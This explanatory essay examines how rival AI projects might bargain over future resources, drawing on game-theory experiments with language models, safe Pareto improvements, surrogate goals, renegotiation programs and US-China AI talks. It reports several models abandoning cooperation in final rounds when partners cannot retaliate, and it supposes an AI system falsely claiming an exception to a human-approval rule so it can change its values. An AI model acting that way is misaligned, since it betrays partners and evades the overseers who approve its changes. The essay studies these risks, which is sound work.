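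The models were also cautious in Chicken. Twenty of the 25 drove straight in fewer than 9% of rounds. Two such models choosing independently would crash in less than 1% of rounds. But a rival that noticed this caution could drive straight every time and nearly always win. Affonso suggests that the caution comes from training that discourages extreme outputs.

The evidence is thinnest for the most capable models. Affonso tested nine of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only against scripted opponents and only once per script in each game. In Chicken, swerving is the best reply to a script that always drives straight, so it is little evidence of how a model would play against an equally capable opponent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released more capable models.

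The models' cooperation rates varied far more than their demands did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Models that cooperated more did not demand less in bargaining, so a developer who wanted to know whether a system would settle for a reasonable share would have to test that directly.

Models in Affonso's study matched their partners' choices 62–85% of the time, but this average covers six games, so it is limited evidence about bargaining. In some of the games, the players have no conflict over where to coordinate, and in one, a player wins by failing to match. Only the two versions of the couple's choice between evenings out resemble A and B's problem. In those, the players get 10 and 7 if they meet, and they would match about 48% of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

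### A bargain with no next round

A permanent division of the lightcone would leave A and B with much less to lose from bad behaviour afterwards. Affonso's results suggest that this could make some models much less cooperative. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell from 47% to less than 2%, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at about 57%.

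These results support DiGiovanni's warning that a party's past behaviour may not reveal how it will act in a one-off bargain, although making a high demand in a bargain is not the same as betrayal in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The tokens and points also had no value to the language models, and Affonso gave them no client to represent and no goal beyond the rules of the game. A system trained to gain as much of the lightcone as possible might bargain quite differently from a general-purpose assistant playing for points.

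None of these language-model experiments let a model bind itself to a demand or read its rival's commitments, either. People made moderate commitments in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, which is mild evidence that the ability to commit need not lead to extreme demands, at least between equals.

The clash between incompatible norms probably carries over to AI projects better than the rates at which people or models fail to agree. It requires only that each side, following its own rule, claim more than the other side's rule would leave it. The rates depend on who is playing, and developers can change how a model plays. Across four generations of OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while across Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A project would presumably train its negotiator specifically for a negotiation this important. If it expected to face a cautious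 rival that nearly always gave way, it would have a reason to train one that did not.

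## Safe Pareto improvements: limiting the loss when demands clash

A and B can't be sure their demands will be compatible, but they could agree in advance to limit the damage if the demands clash. Suppose each demands 60 units and a fight would leave each with 30. An arrangement that left each with 40 instead would be better for both, and neither would have to lower its demand or accept that the other's was fair.

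This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), "safe" because no side ends up worse off, whatever the original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which devotes its 2026 research agenda to SPIs, argues that they avoid two ways attempts to prevent conflict can backfire: a side that lowers its demands becomes easier to exploit, and a side that raises them makes a clash more likely. The SPIs the Center is interested in leave demands unchanged. The main doubt about the method is that the sides might change their demands once both knew a clash would be less harmful.

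### The same game with a milder clash

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. When both countries demand the desert, they fight a devastating war if both have armies, but no harm results if neither does. But a country with an army can invade one without, so each commission does better to raise an army whatever the other does.

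The parliaments can't predict what their commissions will demand, but they can change the commissions' instructions. Each parliament tells its commission not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. For example, it might tie the commission's pay to the result. The instructions apply only if both parliaments give them. A commission that would have backed down for fear of war now backs down for fear of losing pay. One that would have insisted still does, but if both insist, there is no war.

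This argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the rival does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the units of the payoffs. The parliaments don't need to estimate how likely war is, as they would with an ordinary peace offer. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The better choice depends on how they would play Chicken, and a player who expects the other to swerve might turn down the $5. An SPI avoids this dispute because it improves on each possible outcome separately.

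The commissions might fear a pay cut less than a war. A developer could design an AI delegate to value outcomes as instructed, but the other side would have to believe that the delegate did so. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) note in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this seems to require a very clear view of how the delegate makes decisions. They think such transparency is unattainable when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions themselves.

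They therefore suggest a method that doesn't change anyone's goals. In their example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened, and each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or making an announcement. Each hopes to be the only one to send its navy, which would give it a payoff of 5. No single agreement can give both countries close to 5, because their payoffs can total at most 7. Instead, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper. They reveal the papers at the same time, then carry out the plan they have already fixed for that combination. These plans turn each payoff *v* in the original dispute into 0.6*v* + 2.

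| What the countries choose | Payoffs in the original dispute | Payoffs when they choose on paper |
|---|---|---|
| One navy, one announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Two announcements | 2 each | 3.2 each |
| Two navies | −10 each | −4 each |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table gives −5.5 for two navies, but under their formula it should be −4. The countries could achieve −4 with an even chance of joint control or war. Multiplying all of a country's payoffs by 0.6 and adding 2 doesn't change which option it prefers, so each should write down the move it would have made anyway. The gains come from arrangements that neither country would choose alone. One of these gives a single country control of the whole seaway, which is worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other.

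This method can't help A and B when each can demand only 60 or 40. The 60–40 and 40–60 divisions already use all 100 units, so no plan can improve either division for both sides. The formula must therefore leave 60 and 40 unchanged, and a formula of this kind that leaves two numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, including the 30 that each side gets from a clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer's method avoids this limit because the delegates can treat a clash as worth 30 while the parties they represent get more.

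A and B could also sell an outsider a contract that pays out if their demands clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) describe such a contract in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Take the version of the 60/40 game in which two demands for 40 lead to an even split. In its mixed equilibrium, the demands clash a quarter of the time and each side expects 45 units. Suppose A and B promise that, instead of fighting after a clash, they will each keep 30 units and give the other 40 to whoever holds the contract. An outsider who puts the chance of a clash at one in four would pay up to 10 units for the contract, which would raise each side's expected share to as much as 50. A clash is still as bad for A and B as before, so neither has a new reason to demand more.

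It is hard to see who could buy such a contract in a bargain over the lightcone. The buyer would have to give both projects something they valued in advance, then trust them to hand over 40% of everything. The buyer would also profit from a clash, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld have to assume that it cannot influence how the parties play.

### Simulated conflict

In a simulated conflict, A and B commit to bargain as they otherwise would, but to accept the result of a simulated war instead of waging a real one if they fail to agree. If each side is equally likely to win, each can expect 50 units from a breakdown instead of 30, the same as in the mock fight deal described earlier. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

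The difficult part is to keep bargaining as before. Suppose B would have accepted 40 units because a fight was worth only 30 to it. Once the agreement makes a breakdown worth 50, B has no reason to accept 40. A was counting on that concession, so it would rather risk a real war than sign. To ensure that A loses nothing by signing, B must commit to conceding as though a breakdown still meant real war, even though this policy looks too soft given the new payoffs.

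Something must also bind the loser to the result, as with the roll of a die for the lightcone. The method therefore depends on the same binding commitments that make incompatible demands dangerous.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a new, otherwise pointless goal that a party gives its successor so that rivals will threaten that goal instead of the party's real goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017.

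In the earlier example, A threatened to spend six units of its winnings on something B hates. A fight was then worth 27 to A and 0 to B, and Nash's bargaining solution gave A 63.5 units and B 36.5.

Suppose that before A makes any threat, B builds a successor that also hates a certain useless monument. To the successor, A spending five units on the monument is as bad as A spending six on the thing B really hates. A therefore threatens to build the monument instead, since that takes fewer units. A fight is now worth 27.5 to A, and the successor bargains as though a fight were worth 0 to it. Under Nash's solution, A gets 63.75 units and B gets 36.25.

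B therefore gives up an extra quarter of a unit when the two sides reach a deal. If they fight instead, and A wins and carries out its threat, A builds a monument that does no harm by B's original standards. By those standards, a fight is again worth 30 to B instead of 0. A also does slightly better in a fight than before, because it gives up less to carry out its threat.

This can also work if the successor doesn't hate the monument but follows a rule of giving in to threats about it as often as it would to equally credible threats against B's real goals, after allowing for the difference in cost. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls such a policy concession-equivalent. But if A suspects the successor would let it build the monument, A will go back to threatening what B really cares about. A larger discount could compensate A for that doubt, but B would give up more.

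Unlike a simulated war, a surrogate goal may not require a joint agreement, since A only has to choose the threat that suits it best. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if only one party changes its delegate's instructions. In one of their examples, two robots share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal it, so the second guards it closely, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the second no longer needs to guard the resource.

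### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues show how parties could build an SPI into programs that read each other. They call these renegotiation programs. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Each side takes the program it would otherwise have submitted, called its default, and adds a rule that replaces wasteful outcomes with ones at least as good for both sides.
2. The new program reads its rival. If the rival is not a renegotiation program, it runs the default.
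3. If the rival is a renegotiation program, it works out what would happen if the two defaults met.
4. If both sides' rules give the same replacement for that outcome, the programs carry out the replacement.
5. If the rules give different replacements, the outcome of the defaults stands.

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, A and B use programs to negotiate over the values of a superintelligent successor. A's program demands a 50% share. B's demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A's refuses. The demands clash, so the device goes off and destroys everything. With renegotiation, the programs make the same demands, but both also propose that if the demands clash, each side will try to seize power without using the device. The two sides then fight for power, but the device is not set off.

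Each side has a reason to add such a rule even if it doesn't know what the other will do. If the two replacements match, neither side can lose by carrying them out. If they don't match, or if the rival doesn't renegotiate, the result should be the same as without the rule, provided the rival doesn't treat a program worse for being willing to renegotiate.

Exact matches may be rare, so DiGiovanni and colleagues designed a second version in which each program lists every replacement it would accept. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each list can also depend on the rival's program. Otherwise, a side that listed a modest fallback might get only that fallback against a rival that would have accepted something better.

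Suppose A and B can demand only 60 or 40, both demand 60, and a fight would leave each with 30. Each side would get at least 40 in any efficient outcome. A adds to its list every outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A at least 40. B adds every outcome that gives A exactly 40 and B at least 40. The only one of these outcomes on both lists gives each side 40. If neither side has listed anything better, each gets 40 instead of 30, the same as if it had conceded fully to the other's demand.

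The two sides still waste 20 units. A could try to save some of them by listing an outcome that gives B 45. But B might then remove the outcomes better for A from its own list, so the shared rule would have to pick the one that gives B 45. If A offers B no more than B would get by conceding, B has nothing to gain by removing those outcomes.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each side expects to do at least as well with such fallbacks on its list as without them. If both sides add them, each is sure to get at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, even if the two haven't agreed beforehand on a fair division. The proof assumes that a side will add the fallbacks even when it expects to gain nothing from them, which seems reasonable if adding them has no downside.

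They also show that renegotiation can't guarantee much more than this, even over many rounds. Each side may believe that if it holds out until the last round, its rival will make a large concession, so it offers only tiny improvements before then. If both sides believe this, both end up barely above the guaranteed minimum.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the guarantee as leaving no side worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. In the theorem, however, full concession means the efficient outcome that is worst for that side, which may be much worse than what the rival demanded. The minimum is 40 here only because no efficient outcome gives either side less. If A and B could choose any division of the 100 units, one efficient outcome would give everything to B. A's guaranteed minimum would then be zero, so the guarantee would add nothing to the 30 that A can expect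 from a fight.

The guarantee is most useful when fighting is worse than losing everything. If a war would take 140 units from what each side already had, the guarantee would raise each side's payoff from −140 to at least zero. This could matter for parties with opposed values if they had threatened to do things that the other side found terrible. The guarantee would help much less if two projects with linear values were only going to destroy some galaxies.

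### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that both sides know what each outcome is worth to the other, and that they commit simultaneously, without influencing each other's choice. Real projects might announce their commitments to influence their rivals. Advanced AI systems might also respond both to a rival's program and to the beliefs or decision theory that led the rival to choose it. The Center on Long-Term Risk says its unpublished work suggests that the core argument doesn't require simultaneous commitment, but it hasn't yet checked this precisely.

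Each side must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in different circumstances. If B demands 60, A needs to know whether B would have demanded 60 from a rival that refused to renegotiate. Otherwise, B could demand more from rivals that offer a fallback. Surrogate goals might make this easier to check, because if B gave its successor a surrogate goal and then left all the bargaining to it, A might only have to verify the new goal. Whether this would be enough is one of the agenda's open questions.

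The third condition is that each side must be certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, even if the other isn't willing to renegotiate itself. The argument for this belief is that A can restrict the fallback to rivals that don't bargain harder in response. B would then lose the fallback if it bargained harder, so it would have no reason to do so.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two objections to this argument. First, B might avoid studying A's program in detail, because a party that responds to details can be easier to exploit. B might instead check only whether A uses SPIs, and demand more from any rival that does. Second, the published version of the program offers its fallback to any rival that uses the same general method, however hard that rival bargains, so the rival has little to lose by bargaining harder. The Center thinks a conditional offer would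 solve the second problem but has not confirmed it. Until someone does, the theorem gives more reason to think such a guarantee may be possible than to think the published program would provide it.

### Whether a milder clash invites higher demands

Insured people may take less care, and bargainers who know that a clash will do little damage may likewise demand more. In the version of the 60/40 game where two demands for 40 lead to an even split, each side expects 45 units without renegotiation. If a clash gave each side 40 units instead of 30 and their demands stayed the same, each would expect 47.5.

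But suppose both sides know before choosing their demands that a clash will be worth 40 to each. If B demands 60, A gets 40 whether it also demands 60 or gives way by demanding 40. If B demands 40, A gets 60 by demanding 60 and only 50 by demanding 40. Demanding 60 is therefore never worse for A and sometimes better. The same is true for B, so both demand 60 and each gets 40, five units less than it expected without renegotiation.

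One proposed safeguard is participation independence, which means that a side makes the same demands whether or not its rival takes part in the SPI. If A meets this condition, B can't worsen its own bargaining position by agreeing to take part. In simultaneous play, A meets it automatically, because B's actions can't affect A's choice.

For the same reason, however, participation independence would not prevent the rise in demands just described. A demands more because it expects B to take part, and it would have made the same demand even if B had then refused. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a stricter condition for such cases, foreknowledge independence, which requires A to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that B would not take part. A side that demands 60 from everyone, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known there would be no SPI, satisfies participation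 independence but not foreknowledge independence.

The agenda leaves open whether the stricter condition is necessary. The condition would also be hard to verify, because B would have to know what A would have demanded if A had expected a clash to be fully destructive. The agenda quotes Oesterheld's worry that planning to use a surrogate goal in 20 years might change many of the decisions someone makes in the meantime. By the time the two sides bargained, perhaps nobody would know what A would otherwise have done.

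This is also a reason to adopt surrogate goals early. If B first creates a successor that hates the monument and then lets it decide what to demand, the successor will be careful not to provoke threats involving the monument. If B decides on its demands first, knowing that any threat will involve a monument it doesn't care about, it can make reckless demands.

### Choosing between improvements

The two sides may also disagree about which SPI to use. For example, A might insist on a simulated war that gives it a 69% chance of winning. B would still prefer that to a real fight worth 30 units, but could insist on the same odds for itself. If neither gives way, they fight the real war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It resembles the original dispute over how to divide the lightcone, except that the parties are now bargaining over what to do after a clash.

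Sometimes one replacement stands out, as in DiGiovanni and colleagues' scheduling example, where the two AI assistants could fall back on a third time that neither person likes best but both prefer to no meeting. The guaranteed minimum also solves part of the problem, because the two sides can reach it without naming the same replacement in advance. In the 60/40 game, it secures 80 of the 100 units, but the parties would still have to bargain over the other 20.

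The parties would also need the same rule for choosing an outcome when their lists overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this wouldn't start another dispute, because a side that disliked the rule could change its list to compensate. Both sides would then care only that they use the same rule, as they might when choosing a programming language.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) measured how often SPIs exist by generating two-player games with random payoffs, 50,000 for each size from three to nine options per player. SPIs were much more common when players could both choose on paper first and make payments to each other. But payments made it harder to agree on which SPI to use, because each player could ask for more of the gain. Methods that changed the delegates' goals tended to leave the players less to disagree about.

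Games with random payoffs are a poor guide to a bargain over the lightcone, because when two sides want the same resources, every full division is already efficient. This rules out the paper's method in the 60/40 game. The finding about payments probably still applies, since the parties can also fight over any gain they can divide.

### How early decisions could rule SPIs out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, because all parties gain from them. But it doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on, since an early mistake could permanently rule them out. The simplest mistake of this kind is a crude commitment, such as an order to demand 60% and fight if refused, whatever the other side proposes. A system bound by that order could not accept a simulated war in place of a real one, even if it predicted that both sides would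 gain.

A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. Suppose a developer forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception only for surrogate goals, and only when the system could not consult a human. It thinks this would add very little risk, but a system with other reasons to change its values would have a motive to claim that the exception applied.

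Delay can be dangerous too. If surrogate goals work only when a party adopts them before making its other commitments, a project that waits for better theory may adopt them too late. But a project that rushes may choose a surrogate goal that its rival has no reason to accept. The agenda therefore prioritizes finding out which early decisions are hard to undo and proposes a checklist of warning signs for developers and their AI systems.

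The agenda also discusses a gap that Oesterheld pointed out in the original theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that new instructions can be better for everyone than telling delegates to play the game as it stands, but not that they are better than every other strategy a party might use. B could, for example, refuse both and commit to a demand of its own. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close this gap by allowing any program as the default, but their result depends on the beliefs described above.

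The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes that AI systems will eventually help answer these questions. In its agenda from the first half of 2026, the Center says that current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial background material. It calls this evidence anecdotal and gives no error rates, and developers have since released more capable models. The Center plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, overlook an SPI when one would clearly help, or treat disputed parts of the theory as settled. It expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how much the results will reveal about future systems.

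## Agreements made before the AI systems bargain

AI developers, or the governments behind them, could agree on how their systems will bargain, or even on the division itself, before any system commits to a demand. Torges argued in 2021 that developers are better placed to do this than their more capable systems would be later. By then, training may have fixed each system's idea of an acceptable deal, and if those ideas conflicted, the systems would have to bargain over which one to use.

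Greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent bargaining failure. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both saw it as a catastrophe. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed to agree, because they might have had different standards for a settlement or different beliefs about which threats were bluffs.

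Torges expects such differences mainly between systems that developers train separately, which he compares to people who grow up in different societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Torges cites research in which average offers by Western university students were usually 42–48%, while those in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. He also cites a review finding that most studies show less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture. He considers this finding weak evidence, because distrust of strangers could explain it equally well.

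### Why knowing less might help

Developers today don't know exactly what they will want from the long-term future, which bargaining rule would suit them, or what any rule would lead to. They can be much surer that they want to avoid a war. Torges therefore thinks they are more like two friends choosing between restaurants they like equally, where talking is often enough to reach an agreement. He adds that most people care more about avoiding a disaster than about getting a larger share, and hardly distinguish between one astronomically large share and another.

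He also quotes Oran Young, a scholar of international agreements. Young argued that negotiators who know every possible deal immediately fight for the deals that suit them best. If they don't know what is possible, they have to explore together. They may then settle for an inefficient deal, but they are less likely to reach a stalemate.

Forethought's logarithmic model can illustrate how not knowing who will lead removes a dispute over which bargaining rule to use. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning today, but expect that one of them will soon have a 90% chance, and neither knows which. They want to commit now to a rule for dividing the lightcone when that happens. Nash's rule would give the leader 88.5%, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's would give the leader 84.9%. Once they know who leads, the leader will prefer Nash's rule and the other side will prefer Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

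Beforehand, each side has an even chance of being the leader. Each then values Nash's rule as much as a guaranteed 32% of the lightcone, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule as much as a guaranteed 36%. Both sides prefer the second rule, so they agree on which to use.

This works because neither side can tell which rule will favour it. It does not work for choosing between 60–40 and 40–60, because A already knows that it would rather have 60. Torges's argument is therefore more convincing about procedures than about shares. It may also become less convincing as AI advisers improve, since a developer could ask its own systems which procedure would give it the better deal.

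### Compatible systems or one joint system

Torges writes that developers can prevent a clash by building separate systems that bargain in compatible ways or by building a single system together.

Developers probably couldn't write a shared bargaining rule directly into their systems, because specific behaviours are hard to find and edit in a neural network. They could instead agree on parts of the training, such as the rewards, the training environments, the instructions for human raters, and written guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. They could also agree that, in a dispute, the systems would first combine their descriptions of the situation and then apply a bargaining solution chosen in advance. A safe Pareto improvement could serve as a fallback if the systems' demands were still incompatible.

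Shared instructions would not be enough without testing. Stastny and colleagues found that agents from separate runs of the same training method could fail to coordinate. Torges suggests joint training environments or tournaments in which different developers' systems meet before release. A rule could also require developers to test every new system against those already in use. Later developers would then adapt their systems to the first one, but this would give each developer a reason to release first and set the terms.

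A joint system would remove the need for AI systems to bargain with each other, as long as every developer took part. Torges prefers this option, particularly in a close race, because it would also end the race and be harder to back out of. Developers could build the system through a shared engineering project or a full merger. They would still have to settle their disagreements about what it should do, and pooling their resources might speed up AI development.

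Torges is less sure that developers would choose a joint system. An agreement on compatible systems would need little policing, while a joint system needs an organisation that people from rival teams can run together. He knows of no case in which parties merged to solve a coordination problem. The countries that built the International Space Station and the particle physics laboratory CERN were mainly pooling money and expertise. He would expect a joint system if there were only a few private developers and they took the astronomical stakes seriously, but he is more pessimistic about rival national projects.

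Both options still raise the question of who gets what. Each set of compatible habits favours someone, and the builders of a joint system must decide how much weight to give each side's goals.

### Sharing power before anyone leads

Forethought focuses on the division itself, and argues that, on average, waiting makes a deal between great powers less valuable.

In its logarithmic model, the surplus from a deal is 98% of all resources at even odds. If news gives either side a 90% chance of winning, the surplus falls to 60%. News could also bring uneven odds closer to even, but rational parties can't expect this on balance, because their current estimate already includes everything they expect to learn. The surplus also falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance toward even.

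A project that is ahead may still want to wait. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of winning, and in a year both sides will learn that A's chance is either 60% or 100%, with equal probability. Suppose any deal gives each side the guaranteed share it values as much as its chance of winning everything, plus half of what remains. A deal today would give A 58%. A deal in a year would give A 51% if its chance fell to 60%, and almost everything if its chance rose to 100%. A values waiting as much as a guaranteed 71%, so it turns down the 58%.

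For B, waiting is worth as much as a guaranteed 0.7%, so B can offer A more than 71% today and both will be better off. Forethought makes this argument in general terms and concludes that both sides should prefer an early deal. But in this example, any share for A between about 71% and 99% would be better for both sides than waiting, so they still have to agree on one share.

How much the two sides lose by waiting also depends on whether their values have diminishing returns. If both have linear values, a deal saves the same amount whatever their odds of winning, so they would have much less reason to hurry unless they expected that one of them would soon be able to win without much destruction.

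### Whether ignorance removes bargaining power

Forethought compares early deals to choices behind a "veil of ignorance". Harsanyi and later Rawls used this thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own position in it. Harsanyi argued that if they maximise their expected utility, they will choose the arrangement with the highest total welfare. Forethought suggests that deals made under great uncertainty might reflect mutual benefit, while later deals would reflect bargaining power. It calls the comparison imperfect, because real parties know something about their positions, and philosophers dispute whether Harsanyi's result supports utilitarianism.

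The comparison fails when the odds are uneven. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning. People who didn't know whether they would be A or B would choose an even split, because it gives the highest average utility in the logarithmic model. But A knows which side it is, so it refuses any share below about 40%, and Nash's rule gives it 88.5%. The terms still depend on A's strength, even though neither side knows who will win. At even odds, the same rule produces an even split only because the two sides have equal bargaining power.

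When the odds are even, an even split stands out. All four bargaining rules discussed earlier lead to it, and neither side can argue that it should get more because it is stronger.

As shown earlier, however, the range of acceptable divisions is also widest at even odds. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a division by population would give it roughly 80%. At even odds, both countries in the model would prefer this division to the race. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning, it would refuse. Uncertainty can thus make an even split easier to find while also making more rival proposals acceptable. Each of these proposals remains an equilibrium if both sides expect it.

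### What each design leaves open

Early agreements differ in how much they settle. The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What the parties settle early | What they still have to bargain over |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed division | Permanent shares | What counts as a resource, and how to enforce the shares |
| Staged renegotiation | Shares for a limited period | Shares for every later period |
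| Jointly built AI | That one system acts for both sides | The weight of each side's values, and who can correct the system |
| Mutual enforcement | How each side answers cheating | The shares, and what counts as cheating |
| Third-party enforcement | Who punishes cheating | The shares, and the enforcer's instructions |

A fixed division leaves the least to bargain over later, but, for the reason Fearon gave, it also gives each side the strongest incentive to hold out for better terms now.

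Staged renegotiation lowers those stakes. Forethought suggests an initial deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years and commits the parties to negotiate again near the end of that period. It points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

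The weakness is that the odds may have changed by the time the parties renegotiate. In the earlier example, where one side will soon have a 90% chance of winning, each side would value leaving the later resources to Nash's rule as much as a guaranteed 32% of them, while an even split agreed now would give each side 50%. Both sides might also race for a stronger position as the deadline approached, and the first deal could then collapse.

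If rival powers built one AI together, they would bargain over its goals instead of having separate systems bargain with each other. Forethought mentions a 2025 proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop frontier AI jointly. Agreeing on how much weight to give each side's values can be as hard as agreeing on shares. The United States and China could avoid setting weights by building a superintelligence that pursues whatever is good, but they would then have to agree on how it should find out what is good and on what to do if one side rejected its answer. Critics of this idea would rather the two countries first agree not to build a superintelligence until there is broad agreement that they can do so safely.

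Enforcement does not determine what share each side gets, so an agreement must also specify the shares. In Forethought's version of mutual enforcement, both powers grow in proportion, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single act of cheating is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union similarly relied on satellites and inspections to monitor compliance. One of them also limited missile defences, so that each side remained vulnerable to the other. AI projects may be harder to monitor, because one might develop a decisive technology in secret.

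Each side could also hand control to AI systems that would automatically punish a breach by either side. Each side would need to verify that the other's systems worked as described, which might be as hard as watching for cheating directly.

The most ambitious option is a shared military force, controlled by AI systems and strong enough to deter either power. In the past, anyone who captured such a force could have used it to dominate everyone else. Forethought thinks AI systems designed jointly to resist tampering might reduce that danger. It is unsure whether any of these methods would work but is more hopeful than not. It also notes that leaders might reject the most promising ones as too strange or untested.

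### The case against binding early

The side that pulls ahead may break the deal. Forethought points out that sanctions and a bad reputation matter little to a power that can take everything. How soon this becomes a danger depends on the parties' values. By the earlier figures, in the logarithmic model an even split holds until one side is about 92% sure of winning. If values are linear and a fight destroys a fifth of the lightcone, the split holds only until one side is 62.5% sure. The parties whose deal would save the least are therefore likely to need enforcement sooner.

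The parties may also commit themselves before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought illustrates this danger with Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for almost nothing, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Torges argues that ignorance makes developers more willing to agree, but the same ignorance could also lead them to accept terms they would later regret.

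Forethought suggests several safeguards for deals between individuals. The parties could let a future AI model cancel a deal if it judged the terms unwise given what people could have known at the time. Society could also forbid anyone to commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Similar terms could protect A and B, but a cancellation clause gives the side that does badly a reason to claim it made a mistake, and the parties have to agree on the judge. A 10% cap limits the damage from an unwise deal but leaves the other 90% to a later bargain.

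Some critics worry more about what the parties would do with their shares. A deal might give a dictatorship permanent control over part of the universe, and immense numbers of people could one day live under its rule. Forethought argues for sharing because, without a deal, one autocrat might control everything. With at least two systems, people could compare them, and the powers could continue to trade.

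How serious this worry is depends on each side's odds of winning a fight. Suppose a fight would destroy nothing. If the odds are even, an even split gives the dictatorship half of the lightcone for certain instead of a 50% chance of all of it, so the average amount it controls is the same. If it had only a 10% chance of winning, an even split would raise that average from 10% to 50%. The other side could insist on limits, such as a ban on torture or a right to leave. These could prevent the worst outcomes, but they would be hard to enforce across galaxies and would give the two sides more to disagree about.

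### Official talks in late 2026

The United States and China have begun official talks on AI, but none of their announced topics concerns how to divide long-term resources. In September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, after President Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that they would discuss AI's risks and benefits again in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

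On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the November round was still due. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

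Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. China's account called for human control of AI but did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. If both governments applied the rule strictly, AI systems could not launch a major military response to a breach on their own, which would restrict one of Forethought's enforcement methods.

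Modest talks could still lead to larger ones. Torges suggests that agreements on other issues can build trust and give the parties procedures they can reuse. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, also thinks the dialogue could build confidence, but he says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. He thinks competition complicates cooperation because the United States is ahead in AI while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The US government has so far mainly tried to keep its lead, and it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.
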